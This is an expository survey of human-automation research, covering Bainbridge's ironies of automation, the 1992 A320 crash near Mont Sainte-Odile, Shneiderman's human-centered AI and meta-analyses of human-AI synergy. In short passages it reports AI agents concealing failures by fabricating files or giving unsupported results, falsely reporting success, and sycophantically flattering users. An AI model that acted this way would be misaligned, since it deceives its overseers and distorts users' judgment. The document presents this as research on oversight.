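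The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who rushes in when an alarm sounds has to act on much less information.

Even a highly motivated person can't watch a machine effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can make the operator write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the plant uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept, so Bainbridge called monitoring them "an impossible task".

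An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Lists like Fitts's described people's gradual decline in performance as an advantage. Bainbridge thought computers should not imitate this, because operators need failures to be obvious.

She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impossible. The training should teach general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method is more efficient. The most successful automation might require the most operator training, because operators would get the least practice on the job.

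Bainbridge's argument is mostly reasoning, supported by a few small studies, and not all of them favor manual control. In one, pilots did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge therefore gave good reasons to expect trouble when people take over from automation, but not to conclude that automation lowers performance overall. Her argument is a particular problem for Licklider's scheme, because he assigned very improbable situations to people, who will be poorly prepared for them if they handle nothing else.

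### Automation surprises

By the 1980s airliners had autopilots and flight computers with many modes. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and what its controls do. For example, the same phone key can type a letter or a number depending on the mode. Pilots complained that they didn't know how the automation had got into a mode, what it would do next, or how to make it stop. Researchers called these episodes automation surprises.

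Woods and Nadine Sarter collected cases from pilot surveys, incident reports and observations of training. In 1994 they published a simulator study in which 20 airline pilots flew a scenario designed to expose gaps in their understanding of the flight computer. The pilots could operate it in ordinary conditions but misunderstood it in ways that could matter in an unusual situation with little time.

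In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) studied the highly automated Airbus A320 in a full-mission simulation, in which pilots fly a complete trip. Pilots made mode errors and sometimes intervened late or not at all. Sarter and Woods defined a lack of mode awareness as not knowing or understanding what the automation is doing and will do, and argued that the problem does not lie only with pilots. Researchers can put different pilots in the same situation in a simulator, but they choose situations likely to cause trouble, so the error rate in the simulator is not the rate on ordinary flights.

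How well pilots understand automation depends heavily on the event. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected actions by aircraft automation. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19 percent for one event to 86 percent for another. Explaining an event on paper is different from noticing it in flight, but a pilot who can't explain it afterwards probably could not have predicted it.

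### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg with 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the fullest account. The captain had 8,806 flying hours, but only 162 on the A320, and the co-pilot had 61 hours on the A320. They had first met that day, and witnesses noticed a coolness between them.

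The captain planned to use the instrument landing system for one runway and then circle to land on the other, which was in use. The controller expected a direct approach to the runway in use, and at first neither knew the other's plan. When the controller warned of a delay, the captain accepted an approach to the runway in use. On this approach, the pilots had to check their own height at set distances from a radio beacon. The controller offered radar guidance to shorten the route, but it did not line the aircraft up in time, and both pilots concentrated on getting back to the correct line.

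The captain had calculated that the descent should follow an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot could follow either an angle or a vertical speed. One button switched between the two modes, but the same knob set the number for both, and the same window displayed it. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

An aircraft with ground speed v descending at an angle θ loses height at a rate of v tan θ. At 140 knots, or about 14,200 feet per minute, an angle of 3.3 degrees gives a descent rate of about 820 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, four times as fast.

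The descent began at the right place. After about 15 seconds the rate passed 1,000 feet per minute, and soon the vertical speed display reached the end of its scale and turned amber. The captain noticed the aircraft was flying too fast and extended the airbrakes, but he did not react to the steep descent that was causing the extra speed. Sixteen seconds before impact he said, "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend", and the co-pilot kept talking about the horizontal path. An automatic voice called out "two hundred" feet. About a second later the aircraft hit a mountain with the autopilot still on, less than a minute after the descent began. Eighty-seven people died and nine survived.

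People often tell this as the story of a crew who entered an angle in the wrong mode. The Commission of Investigation did not establish that. It found that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, that the aircraft held a steady 3,300 feet per minute, and that neither pilot corrected it. No recorder had stored what the control panel displayed, so the commission kept three explanations:

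- **Confusion about the mode.** The captain meant to set an angle but forgot to change modes, or pressed an identical button nearby. The commission considered this quite probable.
- **Confusion about the number.** The captain knew he was in vertical speed mode but entered the "33" from his briefing without thinking about the units. The commission considered this quite probable too.
- **A fault in the panel.** The mode button failed, or the autopilot received a different number from the one he set. The commission considered this very improbable but could not rule it out, partly because another A320's panel developed such a fault eight months later.

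The US Federal Aviation Administration's summary, *Airbus A320-111*, describes the mode error as "highly probable" in one passage. This overstates the commission's confidence and omits the other explanation that the commission rated just as likely.

The commission criticized both the controls and the crew. The numbers on the panel were three times as large as the letters that identified the mode, and the pilots' main flight display did not show the chosen vertical value. The pilots had left out most of the standard calls. They should have checked their height nine nautical miles from the beacon, where they were already about 550 feet too low. That check might have exposed the error whatever its cause. The A320's window later changed to show a vertical speed as "-3300". Flight International reported that a court acquitted Airbus's former chief engineer of charges over the design.

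### Errors and rescues that leave no wreckage

Crash reports are a poor guide to how often people misunderstand automation. From reported incidents, the Commission of Investigation estimated that crews made this type of mode error, and failed to notice it for some time, about once every 100,000 flying hours. The A320 had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which implies about 14 such errors, one of which may have caused the crash. The true number could be higher, since crews do not report every mistake.

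Knowing the outcome also makes a mistake look more obvious than it was. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, gives the early example of the astronomer Maskelyne, who fired his assistant in 1796 because their observations did not match. Bessel, another astronomer, later studied the discrepancy and found systematic causes. Hindsight can mislead people about machines too. Anyone who knows about the Strasbourg crash will see the danger in "-33" at once, but that doesn't show how noticeable it was to a designer in the 1980s.

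Investigators rarely study an accident that automation prevented. A ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of flying into terrain. According to the FAA, US aircraft flew into the ground under control an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975, when regulators began requiring these systems. After that, no year had more than two such accidents, and most years of the 1980s had none. This is good evidence that the alarms helped, though US air traffic procedures also changed to suit them.

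The Strasbourg aircraft had no such system, because Air Inter had found too many false alarms in early trials. In a simulation, the alarm would have sounded about 18 seconds before impact. An average crew would have needed about 13 seconds to react and stop the descent on autopilot. But the Commission of Investigation thought the result would have depended on how the airline used the alarm. If its charts had warned pilots to expect false alarms at Strasbourg, the crew would almost certainly have ignored the real one. If it had trained them to climb at every alarm and changed the approach to avoid false ones, they would very likely have responded. The same alarm could therefore have saved the aircraft or made no difference, which is a good reason to study the joint system.

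To establish whether automation makes flying safer overall, researchers need accident rates per flight or per hour for comparable aircraft with more and less automation. Crashes and rescues alone are not enough. Researchers also have to allow for improvements in engines, radar and training over the same years.

### Ten challenges and one AI agent

In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (2004), Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues also asked what a machine would have to do to work well in a team, starting from how people coordinate with each other. The ten challenges are requirements they inferred from teamwork and from failures of automation. The paper does not measure how much a team gains by meeting them. The US National Academies later followed the paper in a discussion of teamwork between people and machines.

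They can also serve as a checklist for a recent AI agent. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent from Microsoft that browses the web and runs code for its user. A user might ask it to book a room for a twelve-person meeting.

Three of the challenges concern the agreement to work together, which Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact. The partners commit to a shared goal, repair misunderstandings when they find them, and give notice if they can't continue. The machine must be able to enter such an agreement and renegotiate goals, and its planning software must keep the plan open to revision. Magentic-UI shows the user a plan that she can edit before and during the work, so she can add that one guest uses a wheelchair. It is less clear that the agent can give notice of failure, because it would have to recognize that it was failing, and a language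 model can report success when it has booked the wrong date.

Two more challenges concern mutual predictability. Each partner must adequately model the other's intentions and act in ways the other can anticipate. Klein and colleagues warn that a machine may become less predictable as it becomes more adaptable, which may make people reluctant to adapt to it. This is a difficulty for relational alignment, in which both sides are supposed to adjust. A musician might enjoy it when Musicolour stopped responding to her, but a pilot would not want an autopilot to do that. Magentic-UI's plan makes its main steps predictable, but not everything it will do on an unfamiliar website.

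The challenge of directability is to let one partner redirect the other during a task. Klein and colleagues suggest policies, limits on a machine's behavior that people can change without rewriting its code. In the booking example, the user might forbid the agent to pay a deposit. Magentic-UI also lets her interrupt the agent or take over the browser, and it can ask for her approval before an action that is hard to undo.

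*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) pairs directability with observability, meaning that people can see what a machine is doing and will do next. At Strasbourg the pilots could have overridden the autopilot at any moment but didn't realize they needed to. A stop button, too, helps only if people realize they need to press it.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share. Three challenges involve keeping it up to date. The machine has to reveal its status and intentions, interpret its partner's signals, and help direct attention to what matters. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he had to call and ask. Similarly, Magentic-UI shows its user what it is doing in the browser,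 but it can't tell from displaying a step whether she has read it.

The last challenge is to limit the time and effort spent on coordination. If the agent asked for approval of 40 steps and each took 15 seconds, the user would spend ten minutes supervising a booking she might have made herself in eight. If it asked less often, she could miss the step that mattered. Klein and colleagues describe the same problem in alarms, which tend to sound either too early and too often or too late.

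The *Magentic-UI* paper tests how much occasional help improves an agent's performance. On a set of questions that required web browsing and other tools, the agent solved about 30 percent alone and about 52 percent with a simulated user who had extra information. This suggests that a partner who knows something the agent doesn't can help a great deal. But the simulated user was another language model, so it could not get bored or lose its skills. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to office work that AI agents do and a person monitors. That person might approve 30 harmless steps and then approve the next one without reading it, and a test with a simulated user would not reveal this.

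## Human-centered AI: can high automation and high human control coexist?

How often an AI agent asks for approval determines how much control its user keeps. Engineers have long described this as a choice along a single scale, from full human control to full automation. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers can provide high levels of both.

### The single scale

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of automation in a report on operating undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. These are the levels in brief, with the example of a program that orders paper for an office:

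| Levels | What the computer does | Ordering paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A clerk chooses a supplier and places the order |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options (2), a few (3) or one (4) | The program recommends suppliers |
| 5–6 | Acts if the person approves (5), or unless she vetoes within a set time (6) | It prepares an order and waits for the clerk |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs her always (7), if she asks (8) or if it decides to (9) | It orders the paper and may send a notice |
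| 10 | Decides everything and ignores her | It orders whatever it calculates the office needs |

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, so a single number from one to ten can't always describe a whole system. For example, a hospital scanner may capture an image and mark a suspicious spot automatically, while a surgeon decides whether to operate and performs the operation.

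Shneiderman objects that even the refined version treats full automation as the goal. This seems unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, who offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. But Shneiderman is right that the levels have been influential. The Society of Automotive Engineers rates self-driving cars on a similar scale of six levels, and Shneiderman admits that his textbook once presented control and automation as a trade-off.

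### Two axes and four quadrants

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, put human control and computer automation on separate axes. He gave examples for each combination:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking | Digital camera |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, anti-lock brakes, pacemaker |

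Shneiderman recommends combining high control with high automation for complex, poorly understood tasks whose circumstances vary. He does not want every system to be high on both. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people play the piano partly for the pleasure of mastering it.

A phone camera sets the focus and aperture automatically and compensates for shaking hands and difficult light. It also shows the photographer the picture before she takes it. She chooses the subject, the moment and the zoom, and if the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, she can tap the person on the screen to correct the focus.

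Shneiderman's example of pain relief after surgery is harder to classify. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine. A more automated device chooses doses based on the time of day and readings from the patient's body, but its sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. In a third design, the patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and the device then blocks further doses, typically for six to ten minutes. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger but uses machine learning to choose a suitable dose. It also explains the limits to the patient, and staff in a control center monitor hundreds of devices.

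He places this last design high on both axes. But the patient may have less control over her dose than with the simple trigger, because software now chooses it. The hospital gains control through monitoring. Anyone who claims that a system has high human control should therefore say who has it.

Shneiderman also warns against both excessive human control and excessive automation. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes, so aircraft have interlocks that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, which he connects with that aircraft's crashes. In his account, MCAS depended on a single sensor, but its designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not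 trained to override it.

The 737 MAX is fairly good evidence that automation and human control are separate axes. Boeing could have given pilots more control without making MCAS any less automatic, by describing it in the manual and training them to override it. That control might still not have been enough, because pilots would have had to recognize that the system was failing and respond in time.

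### Tools instead of teammates

Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates, collaborators or partners. One reason is that only people are legally and morally liable for what happens. Another is that designers who imitate a human colleague may neglect abilities that computers have and people lack, such as searching huge databases. He also thinks the word "teammate" promises more than designers can deliver. He mentions a similar concern that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" may encourage drivers to pay less attention.

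His book *Human-Centered AI* proposes other metaphors. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022), Shneiderman prefers "supertools" to intelligent agents, remotely operated "tele-bots" to teammates, control centers to assured autonomy, and active appliances to social robots. Engelbart clearly anticipated the supertool.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, rejects Shneiderman's argument. It points out that soldiers have long worked in teams with animals, so a teammate need not be human. In the report's view, a teammate has its own role and depends on the other members as they depend on it, so a soldier's helmet is not a teammate, however much he relies on it. The report also denies that being on a team implies equal authority, and it agrees with Shneiderman that people should be in charge.

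This answers the argument from responsibility, because nobody thinks that calling a search dog a teammate makes the dog liable for its mistakes. It is still unclear whether the word "teammate" leads designers to make machines misleadingly human. Comparing products from designers who worked with each metaphor would test this better than arguing about the word. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose the term "sidekick", which Shneiderman had already listed among the appealing images that may mislead users.

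### Audit trails, safety culture and oversight

Besides a good interface, Shneiderman wants software teams to build in audit trails, which are detailed records of what a system did, like those kept by aircraft flight recorders. A record of the control panel might have settled the cause of the Strasbourg crash.

He wants managers to create a safety culture by inviting staff to report problems, reviewing failures and near misses, and publishing reports of what went wrong. He also wants outsiders to check the company's work, including regulators, certification bodies and accounting firms, as well as insurers, who can increase trust by compensating people for failures.

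These measures give institutions control over months or years, and they mostly protect future users, though they sometimes help current ones too. Shneiderman notes that after trading algorithms caused sudden market crashes, managers with adequate logs could often repair the damage, but logs are much less useful to someone whose private records an agent has published.

AI agents make audit trails harder to use. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results or fabricating files. They therefore suggest comparing an agent's own summary with the raw log of its actions. An audit trail made up of the agent's summaries would miss the failures the agent had concealed.

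### Control over the goal, the steps and stopping

"Human control" can mean deciding what a machine is for, deciding each thing it does, or being able to stop it. A system may offer a lot of one and little of another:

| | Goal | Steps | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone camera | The photographer chooses the picture | The camera makes most adjustments, and she can change some | She can retake or delete the picture |
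| Airbag | The designers choose it | The device carries them out alone | Nobody has time to intervene |
| Agent told to delete old files | The user states it, and the agent interprets it | The agent chooses most of them | The user can interrupt, but some files may already be gone |

Automating a step means the machine carries it out or decides how to do it, so high automation usually reduces people's control over individual steps. It can still let people choose the goal and stop the machine. Shneiderman's claim that high automation and high human control can coexist is most convincing when "control" means those two things.

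His reply to critics fits this reading. In The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI*, he says that levels of automation perpetuate "the misguided idea that it is a zero-sum game". His counterexamples are phone cameras and navigation, which automate some tasks and leave people in control of creative choices and personal preferences. But these examples divide tasks between the person and the machine, much as Parasuraman and colleagues allowed different levels of automation for different functions. Within a single task, such as setting the aperture, more automatic decisions still leave fewer for the photographer.

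Users can also lose some control over the goal. Cohoon (2026), writing for Berkeley Lab, observes that people now describe the output they want instead of giving precise commands, so AI tools make assumptions about their goals. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old files may learn only afterwards that it counted last year's tax records as old.

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) want people to keep the power to define goals and the final say over crucial decisions. They add that human decisions must take effect, so if a doctor corrects an AI diagnosis, the system must apply the correction. They would let AI decide alone on low-risk routine tasks and require human supervision for moderate risks. For high-risk tasks, such as controlling surgical robots, a person would decide, with AI only providing support. This brings back something like the single scale, with risk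 determining the level. Liu and Xu evidently don't think good design lets people delegate every kind of decision while remaining in control.

### When there is no time to review

Shneiderman's design principles include rapid, incremental and reversible actions, which a camera easily allows. A photographer who dislikes a picture can usually take another. She may miss a goal at a football match, but the camera has done nothing that she needs to undo.

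An agent may act too quickly for its user to intervene. According to the National Academies, a NATO working group listed time to engage with a system and alter its behavior among the conditions for meaningful control. The user has to notice a problem, decide what to do and intervene before the effect becomes permanent. At Strasbourg, an average crew would have needed about 13 seconds to respond to an alarm. In that time, an agent performing two operations a second would complete about 26. Wiener raised a similar concern about speed in 1960.

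Designers can often restore some of this time. If an agent moves deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, its user can review a thousand deletions the next morning. Shneiderman can reasonably say this is what he meant by good design, since the agent is just as automatic and the user has more control. But some effects can't be reversed. Once a stranger has read a confidential document, nobody can take the information back. The agent can delay sending it, but that makes the agent slower, and the user may have wanted an agent for its speed.

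Shneiderman acknowledges the problem of speed in his framework by placing airbags and pacemakers under low human control, because they must act at once. He recommends extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring for such devices. This approach works for an airbag because it has one narrow job. But according to Mitchell and colleagues, testers cannot list everything an AI agent might do, because developers build agents to handle new situations without step-by-step instructions.

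A fast agent with an open-ended job therefore needs both of Shneiderman's remedies, but neither suits it. Its task varies too much for the testing he recommends for airbags, and it may act too quickly for the human control he recommends for poorly understood tasks. Its developers can slow it down, limit what it may do without permission, or accept a greater risk. The first two options reduce its automation, at least for the actions that matter most.

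### Whether the two axes are independent

Even if two things can be set separately, one may still affect the other. A cyclist with an electric motor can choose how much power to use and how hard to pedal, but after a year of riding at full power, her legs may be too weak to get her home when the battery runs out.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that greater autonomy for AI agents makes users less able to oversee them. They don't discuss Shneiderman's framework by name, but if they are right, high automation gradually undermines high control. Users stop reading the requests they approve and lose the skills they need to spot errors, as Bainbridge warned plant operators would. The agent also produces plans and intermediate results faster than users can read them.

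They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, a tired user's quick approval counts the same as a careful one. Training may then favor confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely even if no developer intends it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and some of its evidence about present AI systems comes from early studies and users' own reports. Its proposals imply that designers can weaken the link between automation and lost control. For example, users might record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, or practice regularly without AI. Employers could plant errors in an agent's work to check whether reviewers notice them. But monitoring reviewers is a form of surveillance, and the paper acknowledges early evidence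 that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI.

Shneiderman accepts part of the criticism. In 2020 he listed skill loss and the difficulty of staying vigilant among the remaining questions, and called for objective measures of control and autonomy. Without such measures, nobody can tell how strongly automation and human control affect each other, and his examples show only that a product can seem high on both. A camera is an easy example because a photographer who has forgotten how to set the aperture by hand can still see that a picture is too dark.

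Some later writers have adopted the framework without that caution. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), which proposes a program for teacher education, treats automation and human control as independent and concludes that schools need not choose between banning generative AI and letting it replace teachers' judgment. That may be good advice, but a teacher who has AI grade every essay for three years could keep full authority over the grades and still get worse at recognizing wrong ones.

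### A tool that changes its user

Shneiderman's opponents also argue that some AI systems affect people socially even if designers call them tools. He debated this with the information researcher Chirag Shah and recounts the exchange in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026). Shneiderman wrote that people have agency, goals and intentions, while a computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He evidently meant more by agency than choosing actions as conditions change, since his camera does that when it focuses.

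Shah agreed that AI has no agency of its own, but thought that "just a tool" understated its practical effects. Shah thought that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and obscure who deserves credit for the work. Shah attributed these effects to companies deploying AI systems as if they had agency.

The same note also contains evidence that supports Shah's view. Shneiderman cites a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues on sycophantic AI, which flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. People who used it became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair a relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers higher. A person can therefore feel in control of a conversation that is changing her judgment. Control over the goal protects her less if the machine influences what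 she wants.

Shneiderman considers it a mistake for AI systems to call themselves "I", according to PSW Science's *The 2,499th Meeting of the Society*. In the 2026 note he proposes adding a control panel to chatbots, with menus, check boxes and sliders for the user's goals and the style and format of the answer. He says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. A panel would show people choices they would not have thought to type and remove the suggestion that they are talking to someone.

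The panel could give users more control over what they ask for, but it would not by itself help them follow a long job or stop it in time. It might not prevent flattery either, since a system can support a user's mistaken opinion without using the word "I". Shah suggested a competition to design a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window, and Shneiderman's panel would be a natural entry.

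## Controlled experiments on people working with machines

A competition between AI tools, like the one Shah suggested, needs a standard of comparison, because a person using a tool can do better than she would alone but worse than the tool would by itself.

### Assistance gain and synergy

Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI system answers 80, and the two together answer 76. The assistance gain is the pair's score minus the person's, here 6. Synergy is the pair's score minus the better of the two individual scores, here −4. The AI helped the person, but using the AI alone would have produced more correct answers.

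If the person scores H, the AI scores A and the pair scores P, the assistance gain is P − H and synergy is P − max(H, A). The two are equal when the person scores higher than the AI. When the AI scores higher, synergy is the assistance gain minus the AI's lead, A − H. A better AI can therefore increase the assistance gain and still lower synergy. If the person scores 70, next year's version of the AI scores 90 and the pair scores 84, the assistance gain rises to 14 and synergy falls to −6.

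Licklider's claim that people would think better with computers requires only an assistance gain, meaning that people with computers do better than people alone. The claim that the partnership should last seems to require synergy, meaning that the two together also do better than the computer alone, unless there is another reason to keep the person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, in which case the assistance gain is a useful measure.

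### Experiments on older systems

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106, which gave 370 effect sizes. Most of the AI systems were not generative. Typically the AI suggested an answer and a person made the final decision.

To combine different kinds of scores, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation in the example above were 10 points, the assistance gain would be about 0.6 and synergy about −0.4. Their main results were:

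| | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance gain, all tasks | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy, person stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy, AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that pairs did better on creation tasks because these combine work that needs human insight with routine filling-in that AI does well. But only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the confidence interval for their average effect includes zero. The results show that pairs did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but not that they achieved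 synergy, so Tong goes too far in saying that teams tend to show positive synergy in content creation.

Synergy depended most on which partner was stronger, partly because of how it is defined. When the person is stronger, synergy equals the assistance gain, which is usually positive. When the AI is stronger, synergy is positive only if the assistance gain exceeds the AI's lead over the person.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because nearly all the variation in synergy came from real differences between experiments, not sampling error. The test for synergy is also slightly too strict, because it compares the pair with whichever member scored higher alone, and chance tends to make the higher of two measured scores a little too high. The assistance gain may also be too high, since smaller studies reported larger gains, which could mean that small studies with disappointing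 results went unpublished.

### Generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find papers, decide which ones qualified and extract the numbers. The agents collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, which barely overlapped with the earlier set. The average assistance gain was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61), and average synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18).

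The synergy result depends on only 171 effect sizes, about 9 percent of the total, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Generative AI has therefore not produced synergy on average in these studies, but the small drop since the earlier analysis is not evidence that results have worsened.

The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company do the same. Its decisions matched 90 percent of those based on abstracts and 83 percent of those based on full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest AI systems.

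The most useful result from the newer experiments is that human-AI pairs that divided the work had larger assistance gains and better synergy. Only three of the earlier experiments had given the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Licklider had also proposed giving the partners different jobs. However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Researchers should test this by randomly assigning pairs to divide the work or share it.

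### Knowing when to overrule the machine

Most explanations for negative synergy involve misplaced reliance, in which people accept the AI's wrong answers (overreliance) or reject its right ones (underreliance).

If the person's errors on the same 100 questions are unrelated to the AI's, they would both be right on 56 and both wrong on 6. Only the AI would be right on 24, and only the person on 14. The pair would score 94 if the person always knew whom to believe when they disagreed, and 80 if she always followed the AI. A pair that scores 76 has settled only 20 of the 38 disagreements correctly, and it would need at least 25 to achieve synergy.

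The score doesn't show which mistake she made. She might have relied too much on the AI, keeping 4 of her own 14 right answers and accepting 16 of the AI's 24, or too little, keeping 12 of her own and accepting 8 of the AI's. A warning to be more skeptical would help in the first case and do harm in the second.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They describe experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

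| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If human and AI errors were again unrelated, people correctly settled about 60 percent of their disagreements with the AI on reviews and 86 percent on birds. Always following the AI on reviews would have settled 69 percent correctly. This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence covers only two tasks, and the errors may well have been related, since fake reviews that fool people may also fool the AI.

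Tong also blames a gradual loss of skill, but that can hardly explain poor results in a short experiment.

Another cause is how designers set up the partnership. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* that most systems let people only validate, override or defer to the AI's recommendations. When both partners make the same complete decision, the person can improve on the AI only by overruling it when it is wrong. The freestyle chess players had more ways to contribute, since they also decided which lines their engines should explore.

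### What happens when automation fails

A pair's average score can also hide how badly the pair does when the machine stops working. In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function or also took over later functions, such as choosing an action after analyzing information.

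They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. A value of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
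| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tends to improve routine performance, but it also tends to reduce people's situation awareness, which is their knowledge of what is happening in a system and what is likely to happen next, and to worsen their performance when the automation fails. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. It supports Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people poorly prepared to take over. But the correlations measure only how consistently the results went in one direction, so a designer can't use them to estimate how much performance would improve or decline.

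Suppose more automation raises the score in routine cases from 80 to 90 but lowers the score after a failure from 60 to 20. If the automation fails in a fraction f of cases, the average score changes by 10(1 − f) − 40f, so it rises whenever f is below 20 percent. Automation that fails once in a thousand cases would therefore raise the average by almost 10 points, even if that one failure caused a plane crash.

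The trade-off was stronger in the six experiments where automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90 in this group, but that figure appears to come from only two experiments.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that most participants were students doing simple laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no clear difference in two. Only one of the four measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect. Four experiments are too few to show that experts are unaffected, but they give engineers little reason to apply the averages to a nuclear control room.

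Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scale simulator and concluded that it was absent. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that this had not been a proper test. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found that when automation missed a conflict between aircraft in a simulated air traffic control task, people who had been working with less automation resolved it faster. The lumberjack effect is therefore fairly well supported in laboratory tasks but still disputed for experts at work.

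### When both partners adapt

In most experiments on assistance, the person can learn about the machine, but the machine doesn't change its behavior to suit her. When both can adapt, each adjusts to a partner that is also changing.

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models how a person adapts to a robot as they carry a table together. If she turns the table clockwise and the robot turns it the other way, she may switch to the robot's direction at the next step. A number α, called her adaptability, measures how likely she is to do so. She almost certainly switches at α = 1 and never does at α = 0. A robot that always keeps to its own direction will succeed with a person whose α is 1 but get stuck with one whose α is 0.

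*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent designed for partners who adapt. In its cooking game, two players silently settle on one of three recipes and each contribute an ingredient. Agents trained together can develop private signals that new partners don't understand. Agents trained this way succeeded every time with their own partners but less than 19 percent of the time with new ones.

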